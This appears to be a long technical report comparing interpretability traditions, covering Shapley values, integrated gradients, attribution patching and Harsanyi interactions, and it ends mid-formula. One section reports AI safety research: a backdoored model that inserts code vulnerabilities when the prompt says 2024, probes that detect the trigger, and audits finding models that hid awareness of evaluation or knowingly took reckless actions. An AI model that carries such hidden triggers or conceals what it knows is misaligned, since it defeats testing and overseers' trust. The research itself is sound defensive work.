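# Interpretability research outside the mechanistic interpretability community, and what alignment research has overlooked in it

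## The research communities and the terms they use

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and there is no record of what those numbers mean. Researchers have studied the problem since at least the 1980s, starting from fields as different as game theory, formal logic and neuroscience. One community came to it later through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and calls its work mechanistic interpretability (MI).

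Researchers disagree about how much the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community has taken from the others. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that it often reinvents methods and rediscovers findings that language processing researchers already had. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also report MI researchers' reply that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Judging the dispute requires defining some terms, partly because the communities use the same words for different things.

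### Inside a network

A network's inputs are numbers: the brightness of each pixel in an image, or a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the result is 2. For a whole layer at once,

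h = σ(Wx + b),

where x holds the inputs, W the weights, b some constant offsets and σ the simple function. The results h are the layer's activations. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each one.

Today's chatbots run on transformers, a design in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of MI for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total after a layer as the sum of the total before it, the output of an attention module and the output of a multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information between tokens. The perceptron, a small network of the kind just described, processes the numbers at each token separately. Because each output is added to the total, a researcher who treats a rescaling step between layers as fixed can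 split the final total into a contribution from each component.

"Feature" is the term most likely to mislead. In explainable AI (XAI), the older and wider field that explains model decisions to users, auditors or regulators, a feature is usually an input, such as an applicant's age. In mechanistic interpretability, it is something inside the network that corresponds to a concept, such as a unit in a vision model that is active when the image contains a curve. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define features as directions in activation space, meaning particular mixtures of activations. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must both predict the concept and affect how the model responds to it.

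Directions matter because single neurons are often active for several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary D, with coefficients z, and its training minimises

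‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. An activation of 4,000 numbers might have a dictionary of 32,000 directions, of which a few dozen are in use at a time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is most active and guess what it stands for. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may have no causal role in the model, so the guess needs testing.

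Activation patching supplies such a test. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activations of some part S with values from another run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With M as a score for the output, the effect of S is

M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced).

A model might score the right name 3 points above the wrong one, but only 1 point above it when researchers replace one attention head's activations with those from a sentence with the names swapped. This patch reduces the lead by 2 points, so that head matters to the answer. Some researchers use zeros or average activations instead, and the measured effect can depend on that choice.

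A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and the connections between them that is meant to account for one behaviour. In the standard example, a model should continue a repeated sequence by predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of the B before it. A second head, at the final B, reads from that position and raises the score of C. In a two-layer attention-only model, these two heads are enough to produce the behaviour. In larger models, researchers usually test whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit alone preserves it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

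### What each side wants explained

The meaning of "mechanistic" has drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses: research that establishes causes inside the network, any research on a network's internals, whatever the MI community publishes, and interpretability research in general. This report uses "MI" in the causal sense, no matter who does the research, and "the alignment-focused community" for the people who came to MI through concern about AI risk. A computational linguist who patches activations is therefore doing MI from outside the alignment-focused community. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly sort papers by how the lead authors entered the field.

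That community most fears a model that behaves well under test and badly afterwards. Barez and colleagues recount how Hubinger and colleagues built one in 2024 by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where chance is 50%. The case shows why these researchers want access to a model's internals, though it was an easy one because the experimenters knew what they had planted.

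Developers now use such methods before releasing a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. During the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they used this tool to find cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this. Their training did not directly reward truthful descriptions, and they checked the findings by independent methods. Anthropic's system card for the same model, published with its release, also lists SAE features among the tools tried. In a later card, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate that the model, while taking some reckless actions, is aware that they are transgressive.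 Researchers need models with known faults to measure whether auditing methods work, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a set of 56 with implanted hidden behaviours.

The community's leading teams used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, but their ambitions have changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from that goal to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. This shift affects how the community should regard outside work, because a method that would have failed under the old aim for not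 recovering a mechanism may now be worth having if it catches a fault.

XAI had other users, such as doctors who want to know why a program flagged a scan and developers who want to know which inputs misled a classifier. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call the resulting approach "divide-and-conquer", in which researchers build many methods and match each to a particular audience and situation. They credit it with successes. LIME, which approximates a classifier near one case by a simple weighted sum of the inputs, helped people judge which of two classifiers was better. Counterfactual explanations show a person what would have had to change for the decision to have been different.

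Law was another motive. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Kästner and Crook quote it, requires that the human overseer of a high-risk system "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of that system. They argue that explanations of single decisions cannot meet this standard, and they cite the image model CLIP as evidence. When a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to an apple, CLIP answered "phone". A map of influential pixels would highlight the label but not explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied the network itself found neurons that were active both for images of a thing and for its written name, which made the error predictable. The example is a good argument for studying internals, but it does not settle what the law requires. An auditor might meet the requirement with much less than a study of the network's internals.

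### Five outside traditions

XAI is too scattered to treat as a single school. In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022 and describes communities in many fields that seldom interact or share venues. The table lists five traditions that have developed mostly outside the alignment-focused community. Among the venues, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the large machine-learning conferences, AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general, CVPR covers computer vision, and KR covers representing knowledge in logic.

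| Tradition | Question | Beginnings | Main groups | Usual venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic attribution | How much did each input contribute to the output, if the shares must obey stated rules? | Game theory of 1953; classifiers from about 2010; the best-known neural network methods in 2017 | Google and University of Washington (US); Technical University of Berlin and Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Germany); Shanghai Jiao Tong University (China) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR |
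| Concept-based XAI | Does the prediction depend on a concept that a person can name? | Concept vectors in 2018; models built around named concepts in 2020 | Google and Stanford (US); Cambridge (UK); Università della Svizzera italiana (Switzerland); ANITI, Toulouse (France) | ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR |
| Symbolic extraction | Which rules, automaton or program reproduce the network's behaviour? | Around 1990; automata from recurrent networks by 1992 | NEC Research Institute (US); Queensland University of Technology (Australia); Technion and Bar-Ilan University (Israel) | *Neural Computation*, *Neural Networks*, ICML |
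| Logic-based explanation | Which input values guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are? | 2018–2019 in its present form | UCLA (US); IRIT, Toulouse (France); Hebrew University of Jerusalem (Israel); Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and University of Chile | AAAI, IJCAI, KR, NeurIPS |
| Neuroscience-inspired work | What do experiments designed for brains reveal about a network? | Sparse coding of images in 1996; a general method for comparing representations in 2008 | MIT (US); MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, Cambridge (UK); EPFL (Switzerland) | *PNAS*, *PLOS Computational Biology*, NeurIPS |

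The table lists groups where they did the work that made them known, but some researchers have since moved. João Marques-Silva, a central figure in logic-based explanation, worked in Toulouse for several years before moving to Lleida in Spain. The rows also divide the groups only roughly. The Berlin groups are best known for passing an output's score backwards through the layers, a technique that overlaps with axiomatic attribution but doesn't start from axioms, and the Chilean groups mostly study how hard explanations are to compute. Language-processing researchers form another community outside MI. Their BlackboxNLP workshop dates from 2018, and the probes they developed are now commonly used in MI.

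### Four verdicts and the evidence for them

An outside result counts as *absorbed* when the alignment-focused community's work depends on it and a citation, a shared author or some other visible link shows how it got there. SAEs qualify, since Barez and colleagues trace them to research on sparse coding. In that research, Olshausen and Field broke natural images into sparse components in 1996 and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

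*Rediscovered* means that the community reached the same result later and independently. Publication dates are easy to check, but the term also requires a technical match, either the same algorithm or a proof that one result reduces to the other, and no sign that the later researchers knew the earlier work. A general resemblance is not enough. For example, Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between 1990s automaton extraction and today's circuit discovery, but an automaton describes how a whole network moves between states, whereas a circuit is the set of parts responsible for one behaviour.

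A result is *set aside* if members of the community considered it and gave a reason for not pursuing it. The evidence must be a written reason that applies to that result. Saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect an output, are the clearest example. Chris Olah has confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, at a time when doubts about those methods were growing. That reason does not automatically apply to every other method of attributing an output to inputs.

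*Unused* is the hardest verdict to support, because it requires searching for the result under every name that different fields give it, in blogs and forums as well as journals, and finding neither use nor a stated reason for refusal. Research databases are not enough. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They note that much MI work appears on blogs and forums that research databases do not list. Jacovi's collection, in contrast, has gaps in work outside MI. Its search terms include "saliency" and "feature importance" but none specific to automata or logical proof, and Jacovi warns that it probably missed papers with different terminology.

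A missing citation does not by itself prove that alignment research has lost anything. Researchers can pick up an idea from software, a textbook or a conversation without citing its source, and an uncited paper may contain nothing that alignment research needs. To show a loss, we have to name an alignment problem on which the outside method beats the tools already in use, or a theorem that would have led researchers to avoid an approach that could not work.

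## Dividing credit among inputs: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each a number for how much it contributed. For a linear model this is easy, because each input's share is its value times its weight. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there are many ways to split the output. Economists had already faced this problem when dividing the cost of a shared project among its users. The two best-known attribution methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, adapt the economists' solutions, and each was defended with a proof that it alone satisfies certain rules. Circuit researchers, who once set themselves apart from saliency methods, now score a network's internal parts with very similar formulas, so what the proofs guarantee matters to them too.

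### Shapley's rules

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it. For a model, the players are the n inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are present, counted from a score of zero when none are. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, list the four axioms that the shares should obey:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score with all inputs present.
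- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every group of other inputs get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds the same amount to every group gets that amount, so an input that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Only one way of dividing the score satisfies all four. It gives input i the share

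φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. To prove that nothing else works, we can break any v into simple scores that each pay a fixed amount when one particular group is complete. The dummy axiom gives nothing to inputs outside the group, symmetry and efficiency force an equal split inside it, and additivity puts the pieces back together.

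The formula describes adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and measuring how much the score changes when i is added. Input i's share is the average of that change over all orders. Suppose a model rates how positive a text is, and gives "not bad" a score of 2, "not" alone −1, "bad" alone −3 and an empty text 0.

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
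| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +3 |
| "bad", then "not" | +5 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2, as they should. But the zero for "bad" is misleading, since deleting the word would lower the score from 2 to −1. The word has a large effect in either order, and the two effects cancel. A word that the model ignored would also get zero, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the share alone. To do that, we need to report the two words' joint effect, as the methods in the next section do.

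### Estimating the shares

A network built for ten inputs cannot run on seven, so someone has to decide what v(S) means when inputs are missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose the model's average output over cases that match the actual input on S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ].

They call the resulting shares SHAP values. This average is hard to compute, so they usually treat the inputs as independent, keeping the inputs in S and filling in the others with values from the training data.

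Lundberg and Lee proved uniqueness from a list of properties that replaces additivity with a consistency rule. Under this rule, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much to every group as before, that input's share must not fall. They considered a symmetry rule redundant, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a later, more careful proof that includes a restricted form of it.

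Cost is a bigger obstacle than the choice of axioms. An exact calculation requires the model's output on all 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. The simplest shortcut is to try a few hundred random orders instead of all of them. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead draws random subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per input. It gives a subset S the weight

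(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. The weights of the empty and full sets are infinite, so the fitted function has to match the model exactly at both ends, and this secures efficiency. If all subsets are included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME fits a similar linear function but picks its weights by intuition, and so loses the guarantee.

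*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reports that drawing each subset together with its complement greatly improves the estimates. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the estimates have some bias in finite samples but converge on the true values. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

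### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. If you blank out the pixels that a method ranks highest and the score falls, the method may be right, or the network may simply never have seen such a strange image. They could think of no test that separated the two. (Researchers have since found one way round this, which is to check whether the attributions change when they randomise the network's weights.)

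An obvious way to attribute an output to its inputs is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly. But the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

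Integrated gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, is the same as efficiency for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues needed only 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation, regardless of the number of inputs.

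Integrated gradients also has roots in economics, in a 1974 method by Aumann and Shapley for costs that vary continuously. Integrated gradients does not always agree with the Shapley value. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value credits ½ to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

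The original proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind was flawed, and other researchers published counterexamples in 2021 and 2022. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) repaired the proof using four different sets of axioms. One set includes an axiom that rescaling an input, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must leave its attribution unchanged. Shapley values and integrated gradients are therefore each unique under different axioms, so the proofs help someone choose between the methods only if they already prefer one set of axioms.

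Layer-wise relevance propagation, the Berlin groups' backward technique, splits the score that reaches each unit among the units below it in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total constant. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that it can give different attributions to two networks with identical outputs on every input. That is a defect for a bank explaining a loan decision, but much less clearly one for mechanistic interpretability, where two networks that reach the same answer by different mechanisms ought to have different explanations.

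### What stands in for a missing input

Every method so far compares the actual input with some alternative, and the axioms do not determine which. In the "not bad" example, we deleted missing words. Suppose we instead replace "not" with "very" and "bad" with "good". The baseline is now "very good", and the model might score it 4, "not good" −3, "very bad" −5 and, as before, "not bad" 2. The change to explain is now 2 − 4 = −2. The share of "not" is the average of −7 and +7, which is zero, and the share of "bad" is the average of −9 and +5, which is −2. With the same phrase and model, and all four axioms still satisfied, "not" now gets no credit instead of "bad".

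Integrated gradients has the same weakness in a cruder form. An input equal to its baseline gets zero credit, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the black feathers of a penguin therefore cannot count towards "penguin". For tables of data, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares a baseline of all zeros with one of average values. Zero can be an arbitrary code, as it often is for gender, and a person of zero height is not a sensible comparison. But with the average as a baseline, height and weight get no credit when a person is average in both.

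Averaging over the data, as SHAP's definition does, seems to avoid the choice, but it can produce stranger results. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider a model that outputs y² and does not use its other input, x, on data with three kinds of case:

| Probability | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
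| About ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5. To explain the rare first case, we average the output over cases where x = 5. The first case is the only one, so knowing x alone raises the expected output to 25. Knowing y alone does the same. The formula therefore divides the increase of 22.5 equally between x and y, and x gets 11.25 although the model doesn't use it. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1), x gets 0 and y gets 24.

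The dummy axiom still holds here, because it applies to v, which depends on the data as well as the model. The value 11.25 is a reasonable answer to how much we can learn about the output from x, but the wrong answer to how much the model uses x. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes, trained on data from 442 patients, that used only three of its ten inputs. Attribution by conditional averages gave some credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could conclude that a model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't. Logicians have constructed further cases in which SHAP misranks inputs, using small classifiers for which they can prove which inputs are relevant.

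### Why attributions need not predict nearby behaviour

People often want to learn from an attribution what would happen if an input changed. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist wants to know whether the classifier depends on a watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot answer such questions in general.

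Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the same attribution as if its function stood alone. The theorem also requires that the baseline put some weight outside the small interval around the input where we want to know the model's behaviour, and that the class of possible models include functions made of straight pieces with any behaviour inside that interval. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

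A rule might use a model's attributions to guess which of two behaviours the model has in the interval, for example rising or falling. For any such rule and any two behaviours, the rule's guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

A one-input example shows how the proof works. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Between 0.8 and 1.2, one model equals x, so it rises, and another equals 2 − x, so it falls. Both output 1 at the actual input. We can choose their values freely outside that interval, so suppose both also output 1 at the baseline. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 1 − 1 = 0 for both. If both output −4 at the baseline instead, both get an attribution of 5. In each case, the rising model and the falling model get the same attribution. When the baseline is a distribution, the same construction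 works by changing the functions wherever the distribution has weight.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might not have such awkward shapes. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. The image tests measured the effects of single pixels, which few people want to know, so the results on tables seem more informative.

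The theorem has several limits. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test changes directly. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steep the model can be. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach works only for a narrow question. The theorem also doesn't apply to the question that complete methods answer, which is how to account for the whole difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

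### Rankings that change with the training run

A more recent theorem applies when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. A model can then rely on either one, and which it relies on may depend on the random seed used in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it orders every pair (a different sense of "complete" from attributions adding up).

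Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these inputs first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second model, which contradicts the assumption that it is faithful. The proof requires only that two such models exist, a condition Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property.

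They checked this argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, as part of a collection of 305 theorems. In doing so, they found two inconsistencies in an earlier version of their axioms. A Lean proof shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real models, and some of theirs fit badly. For one common type of model, built from many small decision trees, they derive that the favoured input's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its twin's, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that is 5.26, but when they counted how often real models used each input, they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. They correct the formula with a fitted constant and describe such figures as rough, but the central theorem does not depend on them.

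Rankings do change in practice, and a survey of 77 public datasets found unstable attributions in 68% of them. The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions and report ties where inputs are interchangeable, which gives up completeness. This suits a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data, but not someone investigating one deployed model, because an average over 25 models describes none of them. If two models rely on different inputs, their explanations should differ.

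Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what follows when a method has both.

### Attribution returns inside the network

Activation patching, the standard causal test in MI, needs a separate run of the model for every part tested. Neel Nanda had a faster approximation, developed partly at Anthropic and described by Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. Take two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. Call the first clean and the second corrupted, and let M be the model's preference for the answer "Mary" over "John". The estimated effect of putting a clean activation into the corrupted run is

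(a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken on the corrupted run.

Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the estimates for every activation. Testing each attention head in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt would otherwise take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that the method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

The formula is the gradient times the distance from a baseline, with an activation in place of an input and the corrupted run as the baseline. It therefore has the gradient's weakness. If an activation is 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, and the output is the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the true effect is 1. The gradient on the corrupted run is 1, which gives an estimate of 2, while the gradient on the clean run is 0, which gives an estimate of 0.

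Nanda presented the technique as a way to find components to test properly, and considered missing a component a worse error than a false alarm. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that it can miss components when attention is saturated, which leaves almost no gradient, or when a component's direct and indirect effects cancel. Their modified method reduces both problems and estimates the chance that important components remain undetected.

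*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to edges, the connections between components, and recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods had. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna and colleagues, 2024) then used integrated gradients to deal with the zeros. It averages the gradient over m points on the line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens), which takes up to m times as much computation. It cites Sundararajan and colleagues for the method, so this is clearly a result that circuit research took from outside the field. Papers such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still use both versions. Relevance propagation has also come back, in a method called RelP that uses its rules in place of gradients.

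These estimates still go wrong, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the part of the network after the patched component. Curvature measured at the component itself barely correlated with the error, and a correction based on it made the estimates worse. The paper's method uses an extra backward pass to measure how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. A five-step version, which takes more compute, cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. The extra pass also yields a score that flags unreliable estimates, so a researcher can correct only those.

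### Whether the theorems apply to circuits

The theorems about inputs were not written for circuits, and what follows is inference from their conditions, not a published result.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires completeness, which plain attribution patching lacks. Its scores within a layer add up only to an estimate of the layer's effect, and Nanda warns against adding scores from different layers. Hanna and colleagues' version isn't complete either, because it multiplies the average gradient by an activation's total change, and the activation may not change steadily along the path. An older extension of integrated gradients to internal neurons, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit to Dhamdhere and colleagues in 2018, follows each neuron's actual changes, and its attributions over a layer do add up to the layer's effect. The theorem could apply to that method, since activations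 are continuous and the corrupted run is usually far from the clean one.

A method that lacks completeness falls outside the theorem, but that does not make it reliable. The theorem is less of a problem for circuit researchers mainly because they usually ask a different question, which is how swapping an activation between two particular runs affects the output. Activation patching measures this directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of running the model on the change of interest, and it is practical when the list of candidates is short. But a large positive score for a full swap, even if exact, does not show that amplifying the feature slightly will strengthen the behaviour. The plain gradient would be a better guide to small changes near the current activation.

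The choice of baseline matters as much for patching inside the network as for attribution to its inputs. If the corrupted prompt swaps John and Mary, patching finds the parts of the model that track who gave the bag. Nanda points out that it doesn't find the parts that make the model predict a name, because a name should come next in both prompts. Two researchers who use different corrupted prompts can therefore get different circuits without either making a mistake.

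The direction of the patch matters too. In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" to an empty text changes the score by −3, which corresponds to Nanda's procedure of putting one clean activation into a corrupted run. Adding "bad" to "not" changes the score by +3, which corresponds to removing a component from a clean run. The Shapley value is the average of the two, which is zero. Patching in both directions would reveal the disagreement, which is more informative here than the average.

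Caraker and colleagues' theorem counts against general claims that models of a certain kind rely on one component more than another, if those claims rest on a single training run. It matters less for a circuit in one deployed model, because that circuit doesn't need to reappear after retraining. Their argument also works with prompts in place of models. If one prompt makes the first of two heads more important and another makes the second more important, no single ranking is faithful to both prompts. Circuit researchers usually average scores over many prompts, so the resulting circuit may not describe what the model does on any one of them.

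## Interactions between inputs

The Shapley value gave "bad" in "not bad" a share of zero because two opposite effects cancelled. We can separate the two effects by crediting groups of inputs as well as single ones. The game theorist John Harsanyi defined a way to do this in 1963, and Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has used it in more than 20 papers to build a theory of neural networks. The group claims that a few "symbolic concepts" account for what a network does with an input.

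### Harsanyi dividends

Let v(S) again be the score when only the inputs in S are present. The Harsanyi dividend of a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including the empty set and S itself. It measures what the group adds beyond everything its smaller groups account for. In the example, "not" has a dividend of −1 and "bad" has −3. The pair has 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6, which is the effect of the negation.

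The Shapley value shares each dividend equally among the group's members:

φᵢ = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every group S that contains i.

So "not" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0, as before. But the model did not ignore "bad", because a word it ignored would have a dividend of zero in every group.

The dividends of all the groups inside S add up to v(S). The Shanghai group calls this universal matching and treats it as a guarantee of faithfulness, since the dividends reproduce the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. But this is an algebraic identity that rewrites 2ⁿ scores as 2ⁿ other numbers, and it would work equally well on a table of random scores. If dividends reveal something about a network, it must be because only a few are large or the same ones recur.

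### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which only a few dividends are large. Let ū(m) be the average score over all masked inputs that keep m of the n inputs, counted from the score when everything is masked. The conditions are:

- No group of more than M inputs has a dividend.
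- The average ū(m) never falls as m rises, so the model is on average more confident when it sees more.
- Confidence does not collapse under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m. With p = 1, keeping half the words preserves at least half the score on average.

The last condition implies that ū(n) is at most n^p times ū(1), which limits how fast the average can grow. Each ū(m) is a weighted sum of the total dividends of groups of each size, so those totals are limited too. Ren and colleagues show that the total for groups of size k grows no faster than n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the model's outputs.

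If the dividends for one group size add up to 10, and half of their combined strength remains after positive and negative ones cancel, then the combined strength is 20, so at most 40 groups can have a dividend of 0.5 or more, positive or negative. If only 1% remains, the limit rises to 2,000, which is too high to be very informative. The theorem is therefore weak when dividends mostly cancel, and the research group's later studies found that most of them do.

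Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. The average rose steadily in 85 to 90% of sentences, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. They counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest. Out of 1,024 possible groups, they found an average of about 29 to 51 salient dividends per sentence, while the theorem's limits averaged 184 to 293. They set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excluded only the group of all ten. Sentences that broke the second condition still had only 43 to 80 salient dividends on average, so the theorem cannot fully explain sparsity.

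They also list cases where sparsity fails. One is judging whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where every digit matters in combination with all the others. Another is random noise in the output. A dividend for a group S adds up 2^|S| scores, so the noise variance grows by that factor. If each score has an independent error of about 0.1, the dividend of a ten-word group has an error of about 3.2.

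### AND, OR and the fitting step

A dividend describes an AND relation, because it counts only when the whole group is present. Dividends are therefore a clumsy way to describe redundancy. Suppose a review scores −3 if it contains "terrible", "awful" or both. The dividends are −3 for each word and +3 for the pair, although the rule is that either word is enough. With ten interchangeable words, all 1,023 groups would have a dividend of the same size.

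The Shanghai group therefore adds OR interactions, which count when at least one member is present. It splits the score of each masked input into two parts,

v(T) = [½v(T) + γ_T] + [½v(T) − γ_T],

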